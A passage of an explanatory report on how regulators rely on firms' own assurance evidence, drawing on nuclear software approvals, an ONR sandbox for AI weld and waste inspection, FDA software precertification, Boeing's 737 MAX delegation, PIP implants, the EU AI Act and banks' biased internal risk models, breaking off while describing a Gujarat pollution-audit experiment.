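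If assessors find a weakness in production, the principles call for extra measures aimed at that weakness. Guerra and Sheridan describe an instrument that has been on the market for many years. Its maker followed the good practice of the time, but some documents have disappeared and the staff have left. Assessors can partly make up for this by analyzing the code, testing the instrument with abnormal inputs and studying other users' fault reports. Extra tests may not help with the haphazard maker, because doubts about the process extend to the test results.

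The depth of both parts depends on how reliable the system must be. If a plant can tolerate one failure in 100 demands, the operator may rely on good commercial practice, tests during installation and data from earlier use. By the same rule as before, about 300 demands without a failure would support that figure. Guerra and Sheridan argue for looking at both process and behavior even at this level. As consultants, they have a commercial interest in fuller assessments, but the instrument without version control supports their point.

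### How the NRC approves controls before anyone has finished them

Another reason the American NRC relies on process evidence is that it sometimes has to decide before the software exists. A company may seek certification of a reactor design ten years or more before the first plant opens. If the company had to choose every computer and screen at that point, many would be obsolete by the time they were installed.

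Since the early 1990s, the NRC has allowed applicants to leave some design details open and propose "design acceptance criteria" for them. The certification sets out the steps designers must follow later and the tests the result must pass. General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which the NRC certified in 1997, used such criteria for its digital controls and control room. Before loading fuel, a plant's owner must show that the finished design meets the criteria.

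This keeps the technology current, but it postpones a difficult judgment until delay is very expensive. If inspectors find a serious fault in the control system of a nearly complete plant, the owner has billions of dollars tied up until it is repaired. Precise criteria make a dispute over such a fault easier to settle. A criterion that only required designers to follow a good process would leave most of the dispute unresolved until the end.

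For control rooms, NRC staff use a review guide, NUREG-0711, which covers the company's program for designing equipment around the people who will use it. The 2012 revision divides the program into twelve elements. Designers study problems at earlier plants, decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, and analyze what operators need to see and do. They then design the displays, write the procedures and plan the training. Near the end, trained crews run through accidents in a realistic simulator. Staff can review the plans for all this before there is a control room, but the simulator trials test the actual design. For example, a crew might take too long to find an important alarm even though every earlier step had seemed sensible.

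Operating plants have a related problem when they replace old controls. Under the original process in DI&C-ISG-06, the NRC's guidance for these projects, staff normally waited for factory test results before approving a new digital safety system, so an operator had to pay for most of the work without knowing whether it would be allowed to use the system. A 2018 revision added an "alternate review process", in which the NRC can approve the license amendment before the supplier has finished and tested the system.

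The staff review the system's design and the supplier's plans for developing the software. They also rely on the operator's vendor oversight plan, which describes how the operator will check the supplier's work at each stage and deal with any faults. NRC inspectors can visit the supplier and the plant after approval. The operator therefore does some of the checking that staff would otherwise have done before approval. It has good reason to check carefully because it will use the software to run the plant, but it also has to keep the project on schedule.

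Entergy used the alternate process at its Waterford plant in Louisiana. In July 2020 it applied to replace the computers that shut down the reactor when the fuel is at risk of overheating, and the NRC approved the change in August 2021. But the old system was already digital, and the NRC had previously reviewed the Westinghouse technology that would replace it. Waterford shows that the process can lead to an early approval under favorable conditions, but replacing analog equipment with an unfamiliar system would be a harder test.

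### Trying the approach on AI

Much of the process evidence for ordinary software consists of links between requirements, code and tests. These links are difficult to make when a system learns from examples, because no line of code defines what a cracked weld, for instance, looks like. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard's study for ONR, describes AI applications as generally lacking a specification of the behavior users expect and as making decisions in ways that are hard to inspect. Adelard advises assessors to start with the whole system around the AI, including its human supervisors and any separate safety devices. If a system keeps learning during operation, assessors would have to show that every possible change in its behavior is safe, which Adelard thinks is infeasible in most cases.

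ONR has tried some of these ideas in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal without the regulator deciding whether to permit it. The seven-month project ended in March 2026 and covered two uses of AI. Both involved systems that learn from labeled images and stop learning before deployment. Participants drafted fragments of mock safety cases around three claims: that the requirements were defined well enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would continue to meet them.

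The first use was checking X-ray images of welds. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a proposal in which one AI component detects defects and another identifies which of them need action. A qualified radiographer would review every image the AI had flagged as having a defect that needed action, but only a sample of the images it had cleared. The target was the current industry standard of detecting 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence.

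That target is modest enough to test. If the system finds all of 29 representative defects, the testers can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence, and if it misses one, they need 46 defects in total. But good manufacturers produce few defective welds, and the developers also need some of them for training. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or artificial images, although an assessor would then have to check whether these resemble real defects closely enough. According to ONR's summary, the developers had also trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds. Such a test can't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm over a good weld, and false alarms cause unnecessary rework.

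The second use was handling nuclear waste. In one version, the AI would use video of falling sludge drops to estimate how runny the material was, and a person would then decide how far to fill a container. In another, the AI would pick out certain items from mixed waste, and a separate radiation detector that doesn't use AI would check them. The AI was detecting about 80% of these items, while the existing manual process sends no items to the wrong place. The detector is a sensible safeguard against wrong selections, but as ONR describes the arrangement, it checks the items the AI has identified, so the designers also need a way to catch the ones the AI misses.

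ONR found no fundamental reason why either use would be incompatible with existing British regulation, but it attached important conditions. Operators need people who understand both the AI and the job it is doing, and they remain legally responsible even if they buy the system from a contractor. They have to watch for changes in the incoming data that could undermine the original tests, and reassess the system before using it for another purpose. ONR also suggests starting with stricter controls where the AI's reliability is uncertain and relaxing them only after experience shows they are unnecessary.

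These findings apply to simple systems that each do one task, and in some of the proposals other steps in the work would partly limit the harm from an AI mistake. In separate research that ONR published in April 2026, the researchers reported that nobody had yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, although they thought many applications could succeed if operators combined AI with other technology. The sandbox report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate ONR team would assess any real application. Some of the evidence also didn't exist yet, because the developers of the sludge system hadn't created its training data.

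## What happened when medical and aviation regulators relied on the firm?

The NRC's sorting rule lets an approved operator use one method, at one plant, for one kind of decision. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began exploring a much broader kind of trust, in which it would examine a software company as a whole and then ask for less evidence about each medical program the company made. By then, American aviation regulators had spent decades letting manufacturers' employees judge whether aircraft designs met the rules. In Europe, makers of many products can choose whether an outside body examines their quality system or a specimen of the product.

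### Appraising the company instead of the product

Some software counts as a medical device in its own right because it helps diagnose or treat disease. Its makers may want to update it often, but the FDA was working within a legal framework Congress created in 1976. The agency responded with the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot.

More than 100 companies expressed interest, and the FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to show the agency how they developed, tested and maintained their software, and to allow site visits. The FDA hoped that precertified companies could eventually submit less information before selling a product, and perhaps skip the review in some cases.

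FDA staff appraised companies against five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. According to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the first trial appraisals took three or four days on site. Staff later tried collecting most of the evidence remotely in advance, partly because of the pandemic.

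The appraisers looked at a company's performance measures as well as its written procedures. One measure was the share of repaired defects that stayed repaired, so a company that resolved 200 defects and later had to reopen 10 would have a success rate of 95%. FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that such measures were more informative than procedures alone. It also distinguished companies that could show they followed their procedures from more mature ones that could point to specific improvements they had made because of the data. Similar evidence could have helped ONR's inspectors at Sellafield, who had read the guidance for authors but couldn't tell whether anyone followed it.

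The measures were hard to compare, however. The FDA collected more than 250, many of them overlapping, because companies used different words and formulas for similar things. A company can also improve its defect figures by classifying fewer problems as defects, so an outsider would have to check the definitions as well as the numbers.

### How the appraisals compared with ordinary reviews

The FDA tested the idea on old applications first. Its staff replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal and checked whether reviewers could still do their job. The FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a short statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further review, or a detailed report that they could study alongside the device. A mid-length summary was the worst option because it raised more questions than it answered,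 especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal.

The staff then turned to new applications made through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device. They compared each product's ordinary review with a mock review based on the appraisal and a shorter application. In 2020 the FDA reported that the extra information reviewers needed to reach a comparable result varied from case to case. By 2022 it had decided that this comparison was not the best way to test the program. Every real product went through ordinary review throughout the pilot. The agency said in a page of answers for companies, *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, that it did not intend to precertify anyone during the tests.

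Several of the difficulties were legal. An American agency needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more parties the same questions, and the pilot's nine participants produced few suitable devices. A De Novo decision also sets rules for all later devices of the same type, including those from companies outside the pilot. The FDA could require participants to hand over only what existing law already required. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported during the pilot that at least one medical technology group thought the agency should need approval from Congress to launch the program. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 after concluding that the program was not practical under the agency's existing powers and would need new legislation.

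New legislation would not have solved everything, because the FDA also found that appraisals could not replace reviews of each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. As with aircraft software, good working methods don't guarantee a good program, and only patient data can show how well a program detects a disease. The agency also caused a problem itself by not setting criteria for the early appraisals. It wanted to avoid constraining their design too soon, but the results were too vague to support decisions.

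The pilot also couldn't show whether appraisals identify the companies that make safer devices. The FDA assumed that rigorous methods produce safe software and chose participants partly for their record of quality. To test that assumption, it would have needed to appraise some weaker companies too and compare how their devices later performed.

Companies also change after they are appraised. Google bought Fitbit in January 2021, before the pilot ended, and Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, so a 2018 appraisal of either company would soon have been out of date. The FDA had planned to keep monitoring precertified companies. Without that monitoring, a precertification would have meant little after a few years.

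### Approving a device's changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for a narrower approach, which lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without applying again. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) notes that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices, which makers often design to evolve over time.

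The current guidance for such devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025). The National Law Review gives its date as 18 August 2025; an earlier version came out on 4 December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
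- an assessment of their effects

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and wants to retrain it on images from two more makes of scanner. In the first part of the plan, the company names the scanners and says the program's purpose will stay the same. In the second, it explains where the new images will come from, how it will keep test images out of the training data, and what score a new version must reach before release. In the third, it considers what could go wrong. For example, retraining might improve results on the new scanners but worsen them on the old ones, so the company commits to testing both. If it later wants the program to look for tumors, it has to submit it to the FDA for another review.

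The second part needs care because the company can try more than once. Suppose a retrained version falls slightly short of the required performance but has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the company tests 14 such versions, each on a fresh set of images, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. A reviewer who approved the passing score without asking how many attempts the company could make would have approved a much weaker test than intended.

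An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other medical staff position an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before Congress passed the new law, and the maker's application included a plan for future changes. The agency therefore reviewed the device itself before agreeing to let the company change it.

Change control plans differ from Pre-Cert mainly in that the FDA first examines a particular device and its clinical evidence, and only then relies on the company for a limited set of changes. The arrangement can't help with improvements that nobody foresaw, but it requires much less trust in the company. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software* mentions an August 2024 draft in which the agency applies the same idea to devices without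 AI.

### Company employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every aircraft made in the United States before anyone can sell or use it there. Its staff is limited, and the engineers who know a new aircraft best work for its manufacturer. The law therefore allows the FAA to delegate some of the certification work, as aviation authorities in other countries do.

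In 2005 the FAA created its present system, Organization Designation Authorization, in which a unit inside an authorized company carries out certification tasks on the agency's behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the members of its unit were called authorized representatives. They were Boeing employees whose job was to judge for the FAA whether the company's designs met the agency's requirements. The system was meant to let companies handle familiar, low-risk designs so that FAA staff could concentrate on new or safety-critical ones.

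Company employees who represent the regulator have a conflict of interest, and the FAA had already seen it cause trouble at Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that FAA investigations found Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company instead. The investigations led to a settlement in 2015, in which Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. The committee called the fine insignificant compared with Boeing's gross profits of more than $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations.

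### What the FAA did not see in the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines and their position affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed, and it relied on one sensor at a time.

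According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. The House committee's investigators later spent 18 months finding out what the agency had missed. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's harshest judgments are open to dispute, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

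In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. These concerns closely resembled what happened in the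 later crashes, but Boeing did not properly address them and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. A few hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who gave permission didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. Investigators couldn't tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval of the redesign with the request to the FAA.

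That November, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision, but an arrangement that depends on employees' independence has a serious problem if more than a third of them feel pressured.

### Two different failures

The authorized representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but they did not tell it things it would have wanted to know. This was a failure of delegation. The committee acknowledges that not all of these cases broke the agency's rules, and that in several the representatives had no duty to report what they knew. The lack of such a duty was a serious gap. The main reason to use a company's own engineers is that they know the aircraft best, and the FAA had not required them to share the most useful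 part of that knowledge.

The removal of MCAS from the manual resulted from a failure of disclosure. The FAA had not delegated this decision, but its officials made it using outdated information about the system. Ending delegation would not have prevented that, because FAA engineers also depend on the company to tell them when a design changes. In a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A jury later acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, of fraud.

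Each failure made the other worse. When company employees do most of the detailed checking, FAA staff have fewer chances to notice a change that nobody has told them about. Boeing also presented MCAS as part of an older system, which made it look like a familiar design whose review the FAA could safely delegate.

The FAA also made mistakes. Its offices did not share information about MCAS properly, and according to the committee, its managers sometimes overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor. In a draft survey from February 2020, 43% of the FAA safety employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much. Delegating less would give the agency's experts more of the work, but that will not help much if managers overrule them in the company's favor.

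A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged the system more favorably. It concluded in January 2020 that delegation was well established and effective, and recommended improving it. The House investigators argued that the rules must be flawed if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months. The long safety record of American airlines supports delegating the approval of ordinary parts. It is much weaker evidence for delegating the approval of a new system whose importance the manufacturer has played down, and in that case the House investigators have the better argument.

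### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which deals with both kinds of failure. To strengthen delegation, it requires the FAA to approve new members of a company's certification unit and prohibits supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with the unit's work. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating the approval of certain critical features. If the FAA had looked closely at the four-second assumption, it might have asked for the simulator results.

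The act requires makers of large aircraft to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path or operate important controls without a command from the crew, a description that fits MCAS almost exactly. The rule should cover similar systems in the future, though a new danger may take a form that it doesn't cover.

An expert panel set up by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs. It's hard to see how any rule could remove them entirely while the company employs the people who check its work.

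The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate, renewing Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let the company issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. This is a clever way to restore trust gradually, because both sets of inspectors see aircraft from the same production lines. If the FAA finds noticeably more faults in its weeks than Boeing does in its own, the agency has reason to doubt Boeing's checks.

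### Europe lets manufacturers choose

For many riskier products, European Union law requires a check by a notified body, an organization designated by a national government. The manufacturer can often choose what the body will examine. In a type examination, the body checks a specimen or design of the product, and the manufacturer must then make sure that everything it produces matches. Under full quality assurance, the body audits the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing its products, and the manufacturer declares that each one complies. For medical devices, full quality assurance also includes a review of technical documents, which is more thorough for the riskiest devices.

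The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under the quality assurance route. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing.

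A type examination might not have caught the fraud either, because PIP could have submitted a good specimen. Testing implants from hospital stocks might have caught it, and so might comparing the company's purchases of approved silicone with the number of implants it sold. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. Under the newer Medical Device Regulation, they must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

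The EU's AI Act adapts these ideas in its procedures for assessing high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants. Its separate duties for general-purpose models don't use these procedures. Under Annex VI, the company checks its own quality system, its technical documents, and whether it developed the AI system as those documents describe, with no outside body involved. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality system and the documents for the particular AI system. It can examine training and test data and ask for more tests or run its own. If it has exhausted other reasonable means, it can also ask for access to the trained model. Annex VII combines process review with product review, and the act has no separate route based only on examining a specimen.

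Most of the high-risk uses listed in the act, including hiring and education, go through Annex VI. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the company can choose between Annex VI and Annex VII if it has fully applied the relevant official standards or specifications. Otherwise it must use Annex VII. The reasoning resembles the NRC's in the Perry case, where clear criteria replaced a regulator's judgment. AI in a medical device or another product that needs approval under its own law mostly follows that law's procedure.

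A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This looks much like an American change control plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan for a medical device, while a company using Annex VI approves its own.

### What came back to the regulator

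| Arrangement | What an outside body approved | What came back for review | How trouble came to light, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Precertification pilot | Nothing; the FDA appraised companies without certifying them | Every product | Comparison with ordinary reviews showed the limits of appraisals |
| Change control plan | One device, plus specified changes and the method for testing them | Changes outside the plan | Failed tests or problems in use |
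| Boeing's delegation for the 737 MAX | The company's certification unit | Designs that the FAA recognized as new or critical | Two crashes |
| PIP's quality assurance | The company's quality system | The quality system, at announced visits | Ruptured implants and a government inspection |
| AI Act, Annex VI | Nothing in advance | Substantial modifications, which the company assesses itself | Monitoring by the company or checks by national authorities |

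In both disasters, whether the outside body looked more closely depended largely on what the company told it. Boeing could avoid attention by describing MCAS as an extension of an older system, and PIP could prepare for each visit. A change control plan is less vulnerable to this problem because the company has to commit to its limits and passing scores before it knows how the new version will perform. But the company still runs the tests, so the FDA depends on it to report the results honestly.

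In both disasters, the company also had evidence of the problem long before anyone was hurt or the public found out. Boeing had the simulator result six years before the first crash, and PIP knew what it was buying. The FAA and TÜV Rheinland could have found the problems without a better theory of risk if they had seen ordinary test and purchase records that the companies had not chosen to show them.

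## Do firms bias the risk assessments they are trusted to produce?

Boeing and PIP show that a company can hide bad news, but two scandals can't show how common this is or which companies are most likely to do it. Banking offers better evidence. Large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and trades, and regulators use those estimates to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Researchers can compare the estimates with actual losses, or with other banks' estimates for the same loan.

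### How a bank's own model sets its capital

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have put into the business or left there. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum as a share of the bank's "risk-weighted assets". A $100 million loan counts in full if its risk weight is 100%, and as $50 million if its weight is 50%. If the minimum is 8%, the bank needs $8 million of capital in the first case and $4 million in the second. Banks generally find capital an expensive way to fund loans, so they prefer low weights.

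The first Basel Accord, a set of rules from an international committee of bank supervisors, gave every corporate loan in good standing a risk weight of 100%, however strong the borrower. The second accord, in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower defaults, how much the borrower would owe at default, and what share of that the bank would lose. A formula turns these estimates into a risk weight.

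Supervisors approve these models much as the NRC approves a method for sorting equipment. Plosser and Santos (2014) explain in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* that a bank first goes through a "parallel run", in which it calculates its capital requirement with its own model while the ordinary rules still apply. Once the regulator approves the switch, the bank's estimates determine its capital, and nobody has to approve the estimate for each loan. Supervisors still oversee the models, but Plosser and Santos note that the rules specify no penalty for a model that performs poorly.

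### Estimates, defaults and second opinions

German banks moved to the new system in stages, so for a time one bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the standard rules. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used data on individual loans to study the change, and found that banks systematically underreported risk and that those with more to gain underreported it more. A working-paper version reports a gap of 0.5 to 1 percentage points between the banks' estimates and actual default rates.

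Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, even though they had lower risk weights. An early version of *The limits of model-based regulation* adds that banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans. A failure to foresee a bad economy wouldn't explain why banks charged more for loans that they reported as safer. More likely, their loan officers knew about risks that the regulatory estimates left out.

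Plosser and Santos compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loans. American banks often share large loans, and since 2009 regulators have collected each bank's own estimates for them. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks judging the same borrower at the same time should have given similar estimates of its chance of default, but some gave estimates consistently above the group's median and others consistently below it.

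Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap in reported risk between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach a percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. It was wider for larger loans, riskier borrowers and private companies, which outsiders know less about.

This comparison can't show which bank was right, and banks with little capital might just be run by more optimistic people. But Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in optimism as the explanation. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. An optimistic bank should use the same estimate for pricing and for regulation, so this result suggests that the banks knew more than they reported.

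### Banks short of capital shade the most

Trading tests a bank's risk estimates faster than lending does, because the bank learns every day whether it has made or lost money. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often losses exceeded the reported "value at risk" at 16 large commercial banks in North America and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Under the rules then in force, banks reported this figure as the loss they expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher figure, so an honest and competent bank should have about 0.63 of these larger losses, called "exceptions", per quarter, whatever it trades.

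Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. Because the financial crisis surprised almost everyone, the authors adjusted for conditions in each quarter and for each bank's usual record. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter, over twice the average. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The effect was also nearly twice as large for banks whose share price had recently fallen by at least 5%.

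Banks appear to bias their risk estimates downward most when they are short of capital and would find it hard to raise more. This is especially serious for a regulator because those banks are also the least able to absorb an unreported loss. A bank's record of accurate reporting in normal times is therefore weak evidence that it will report accurately in a crisis.

A second test used regulators' grading of banks by their number of exceptions. Up to four in a year put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red. Entering the yellow zone brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement, so a bank in the green zone has more reason to be careful than one already on course for yellow. Banks barely on course for yellow averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just short of that point. However, only 24 observations in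 the whole study fell in the yellow group, and a bank with a bad model may keep having exceptions. But low capital also had a stronger effect among the yellow banks, which is harder to explain by bad models alone.

### When shading pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain from a crime against the chance and cost of being caught. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes a similar choice for banks, between lower capital requirements now and higher penalties later. In its simplest form, a firm shades its assessment when

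G > p × F

where G is the gain from shading, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty, all as the firm sees them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank with large reserves could hold $100 million less capital by shading its risk assessments. It could easily raise that capital instead, at an extra cost of perhaps $2 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is $50 million, the expected penalty is $5 million, which is more than the bank would save. Shading would pay only if the chance of detection fell below 4%.

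A second bank is near failure. Investors don't trust it, so it would have to sell good assets cheaply to meet the requirement, at a cost of $20 million. It also has a 60% chance of collapsing before anyone can collect the penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.4 × $50 million, or $2 million, a tenth of what the bank would gain by understating its risk. Even if detection were certain, the expected penalty would only equal the gain. More frequent inspections alone therefore can't deter this bank, although the regulator can easily deter the first.

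The penalty for understating trading risk was also weaker than it looked. The capital requirement was normally three times the ten-day value at risk, and the multiplier rose to at most four as exceptions accumulated. Begley and colleagues estimate, on some simplifying assumptions, that a bank with equity one standard deviation lower understated its risk by about 20%. If the true value at risk is $100 million, an honest bank needs $300 million of capital, while a bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million. If trading results follow a bell curve, the second bank should have about eight exceptions a year instead of two or three, so a regulator will probably notice. But even at the maximum multiplier, it needs $320 million, only $20 million more than the honest bank.

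If the bank then starts reporting honestly while the multiplier is still four, its requirement rises to $400 million. Shading now saves it $80 million instead of $60 million, so the penalty gives it a stronger reason to continue. The multiplier by itself was therefore a poor deterrent for a bank already in trouble. Regulators could also demand more data from a bank in the yellow zone and, in extreme cases, make a bank in the red zone replace its model with a punitive standard formula.

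### Limiting what a firm can gain

Basel's final reforms limit how much a bank can gain by using its own models. The bank must also calculate its risk-weighted assets under the standard rules, and its total can't fall below 72.5% of the standard result. This limit, called the output floor, replaced an older one from the second accord. For example, if a bank's risk-weighted assets come to $1,000 billion under the standard rules and $600 billion under its own models, it has to use $725 billion.

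The floor prevents the most extreme shading but still allows some. Suppose another bank has the same standard result and an honest estimate of $900 billion. It can shade its estimate down to the floor of $725 billion, a reduction of 19%. A third bank, whose honest estimate is $650 billion, gains nothing by shading because it has to use $725 billion anyway. It also gains little by measuring its risks well, and better measurement was the original reason for letting banks use models.

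Most countries have adopted the floor or soon will. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) reports that Britain published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply most of them from January 2027. British regulators will phase in the floor until January 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*. The EU's rules took effect in January 2025, but Mondaq's *Splintering of the international capital framework* notes that the floor won't apply in full until 2032.

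US regulators, by contrast, proposed rules in March 2026 without a general 72.5% floor. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that the proposal would also remove most internal models for credit and operational risk and keep them mainly for trading. It therefore argues that the proposal is no precedent for weakening the floor in Europe, where banks would keep their models. That seems right, since a floor under modelled results matters much less if banks no longer use the models.

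CEPS also calls the case for weakening the European floor flimsy, and finds no evidence that capital requirements have held back bank lending in the euro area. The overall increase in required capital appears modest. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*, a Risk.net article, reports the Basel Committee's estimate for 84 large international banks at the end of 2024. The increase may be much larger than this average at the banks with the lowest modelled figures, but those are also the banks whose figures most need checking.

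Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) would go further and rely more on simple measures, such as the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. A bank can't lower that requirement by adjusting a default estimate. But if two loans need the same capital, the bank has a reason to choose the riskier one with the higher interest rate. A regulator can reduce this problem by using a simple limit as a backstop to the models.

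### Asking for a plan without punishing the answer

A firm also gains little from biasing its assessment if an honest one would cost it little. Under a planning rule like the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, a manager who discovers a wasteful process can write it down without committing the company to an expensive repair.

Fourteen American states adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the differences between states to study how the rules affected about 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants subject to the rules reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than other plants did, and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do, even when the government doesn't dictate the result.

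The data on releases came from the plants. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the reported improvement might therefore not reflect an actual fall in pollution. Firms also probably find the cheapest ways to cut pollution in their first plans, so a fall in the early years is weak evidence that planning will keep reducing pollution a decade later. And a planning rule loses its main advantage once the regulator uses the plan to decide whether to grant permission, because an honest answer can then do the firm serious harm.

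### Raising the chance of detection

Bias in a risk assessment is hardest to detect when bad outcomes are rare. In Plosser and Santos's data, the median estimated chance of default was 0.7%. A bank with 200 such loans would expect 1.4 defaults a year if that estimate was right and 2.4 if the true chance was 1.2%. A supervisor couldn't tell from one year's defaults which was true. Reactor accidents are so much rarer than loan defaults that a regulator has to check the assessment directly instead of comparing it with outcomes.

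A regulator can rely on outside auditors, but it matters who pays them. Since 1996 the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

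Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one, plants kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
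- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

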